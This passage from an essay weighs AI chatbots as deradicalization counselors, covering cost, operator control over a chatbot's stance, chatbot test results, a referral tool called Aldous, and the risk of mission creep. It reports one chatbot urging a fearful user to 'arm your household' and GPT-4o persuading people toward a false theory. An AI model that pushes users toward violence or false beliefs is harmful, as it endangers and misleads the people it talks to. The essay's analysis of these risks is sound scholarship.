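An AI counterpart's low cost would be new. The general-purpose chatbots in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests averaged 393 words per response, so three responses would come to about 1,200 words, or 1,600 tokens, the fragments of text AI companies charge for. At $50 per million tokens, those responses would cost eight cents. If reading the user's messages and other overheads raised this to ten cents, an institution could hold one such conversation with each of a million people for $100,000. The Saudi course needed three teachers for six weeks to teach at most twenty men.

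A model can make the conversations cheaper, but a program must still pay for the practical help that people need and a model cannot give. An institution that only wants to correct opinions, though, may think conversation is enough. Relying on human labor has also limited abuses, because governments had to recruit persuaders who could refuse to take part or disclose what they knew. Fourteen sheikhs declined to join al-Hitar in Yemen, and someone leaked Zhu Hailun's order from Xinjiang. A government with a compliant model needs the cooperation of far fewer people.

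Developers can build some of that resistance into a model, as GPT-5.2's refusals to promote conspiracy theories showed. But a government can choose another model, or retrain one released for anyone to modify.

Another new feature is that one system can argue for or against almost any belief. In the conspiracy experiments, GPT-4o moved undecided people about as far toward a false theory as away from it. In the Institute's tests, products also differed in which way they pushed users. Claude tried to calm them down, while Arya told one who feared migrant crime, "Arm your household now."

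Lawyers and debaters, like AI systems, can argue either side, but deradicalization counselors have usually earned trust through things that are hard to fake or switch, such as years of religious study or a past in the movement. A cleric who preached against suicide bombing one day and for it the next would lose his audience. The operator of an AI system can reverse its position in every conversation on the same day by changing a few lines of instructions. Users who each talk to it separately may be unable to notice.

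Varga raises the related possibility that when an AI reflects a person's own language and reasoning back to him, he may experience the resulting beliefs as his own. Varga thinks this would undermine deradicalization, which often relies on showing people that a recruiter or movement deceived them. The idea is part of a framework he developed, and he offers no experiment that tests it. If he is right, it applies equally to an AI that talks people out of extremism. Jonas might be sure he had worked everything out for himself, but his certainty would be poor evidence of how much the chatbot had influenced him.

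### The case for AI counselors

The best argument for AI counselors is that people already discuss their grievances with chatbots, so the choice is between good and bad responses. A user who tells Nomi that feminism has ruined his life will get an answer whether or not anyone in deradicalization approves, and the Institute's tests suggest that Claude would give him a better one. Improving these answers doesn't require detention, referral or a new institution.

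AI would also reach people whom no program reaches. Blasiak argues that earlier online efforts, such as redirecting people's searches through advertisements, were mostly a single contact that led to nothing further. A chatbot can continue the conversation. There is some evidence from mental health care that chatbots using cognitive behavioral therapy make people more willing to seek help offline. A chatbot can also be patient with someone who takes months to admit a doubt, and it is less likely than a police officer or imam to make him feel judged.

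One reply is that being reachable is different from being trusted. Many extremists distrust both technology companies and governments, and ThroughLine works for technology companies and would take guidance from an initiative that includes governments. Eighty percent of the participants chose to talk to Aldous, which is some evidence against this reply. But they were already in rehabilitation programs, where refusing might have looked bad even if nobody penalized it. Extremists outside such programs don't have that reason to agree.

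Calling a chatbot nonjudgmental is also misleading. Aldous may never sound shocked, but it writes a psychological profile of each person and sends it to the staff. Most importantly, a nonjudgmental chatbot would let a person say something shocking without consequences, and no responsible operator can promise that to someone who describes a planned attack. The operator can at most set a high threshold for reporting and state it plainly at the start.

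Patience can also have drawbacks. Someone who can talk to a friendly machine at any hour may put off the harder job of finding new friends, and Champion warns that users can become attached to a chatbot or dependent on it. That risk is probably small in a single conversation and larger over the months of contact that a serious change of belief seems to take. Blasiak says there is no good evidence in this field on how such long contact affects people, and wants chatbots limited to early, low-risk cases until there is. That limit would exclude the kind of people Mythos Labs built Aldous for.

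### The case against them

The most worrying feature of an AI counselor is that its operator can extend it to other beliefs without changing anything users see. The list of beliefs that trigger a redirect could begin with support for mass murder and later include opposition to immigration, hostility to the police or doubts about an official account of a disaster. Programs run by people have expanded in this way too. Saudi officials, for example, sent a peaceful critic to their rehabilitation center. His friends and a human rights group could notice because officials had to move him into a building, but a company can lengthen a list in its software without anyone outside seeing it.

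Defenders can answer that the danger already exists, because any government that wants to argue with its citizens can rent a language model and would gain little from ThroughLine's tool. Refusing to build a counselor for neo-Nazis would deny them help without reducing that government's power.

That is a good answer for a chatbot that people seek out. It is weaker for a system that flags users, which needs more than the model. It also needs software that sorts people by what they say in private, agreements on who receives the results, and a public used to companies intervening when someone's opinions worry them. Governments can't rent these, but once they exist, a minister who wants to add a category of people only needs to send a request.

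Several fairly ordinary safeguards could limit the drift. The operator could publish the list of triggers, have an outside body approve changes and hear complaints, and tell users why it redirected them. In late 2025 the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe urged groups that work against extremism to consult the people they serve and consider small pilots, warning that some might rush to adopt the technology before weighing its risks (OSCE (2025)). A small pilot could show whether people accept an offer of an AI conversation and whether they reach human help afterwards, but not whether the list would stay short once the system had millions of users.
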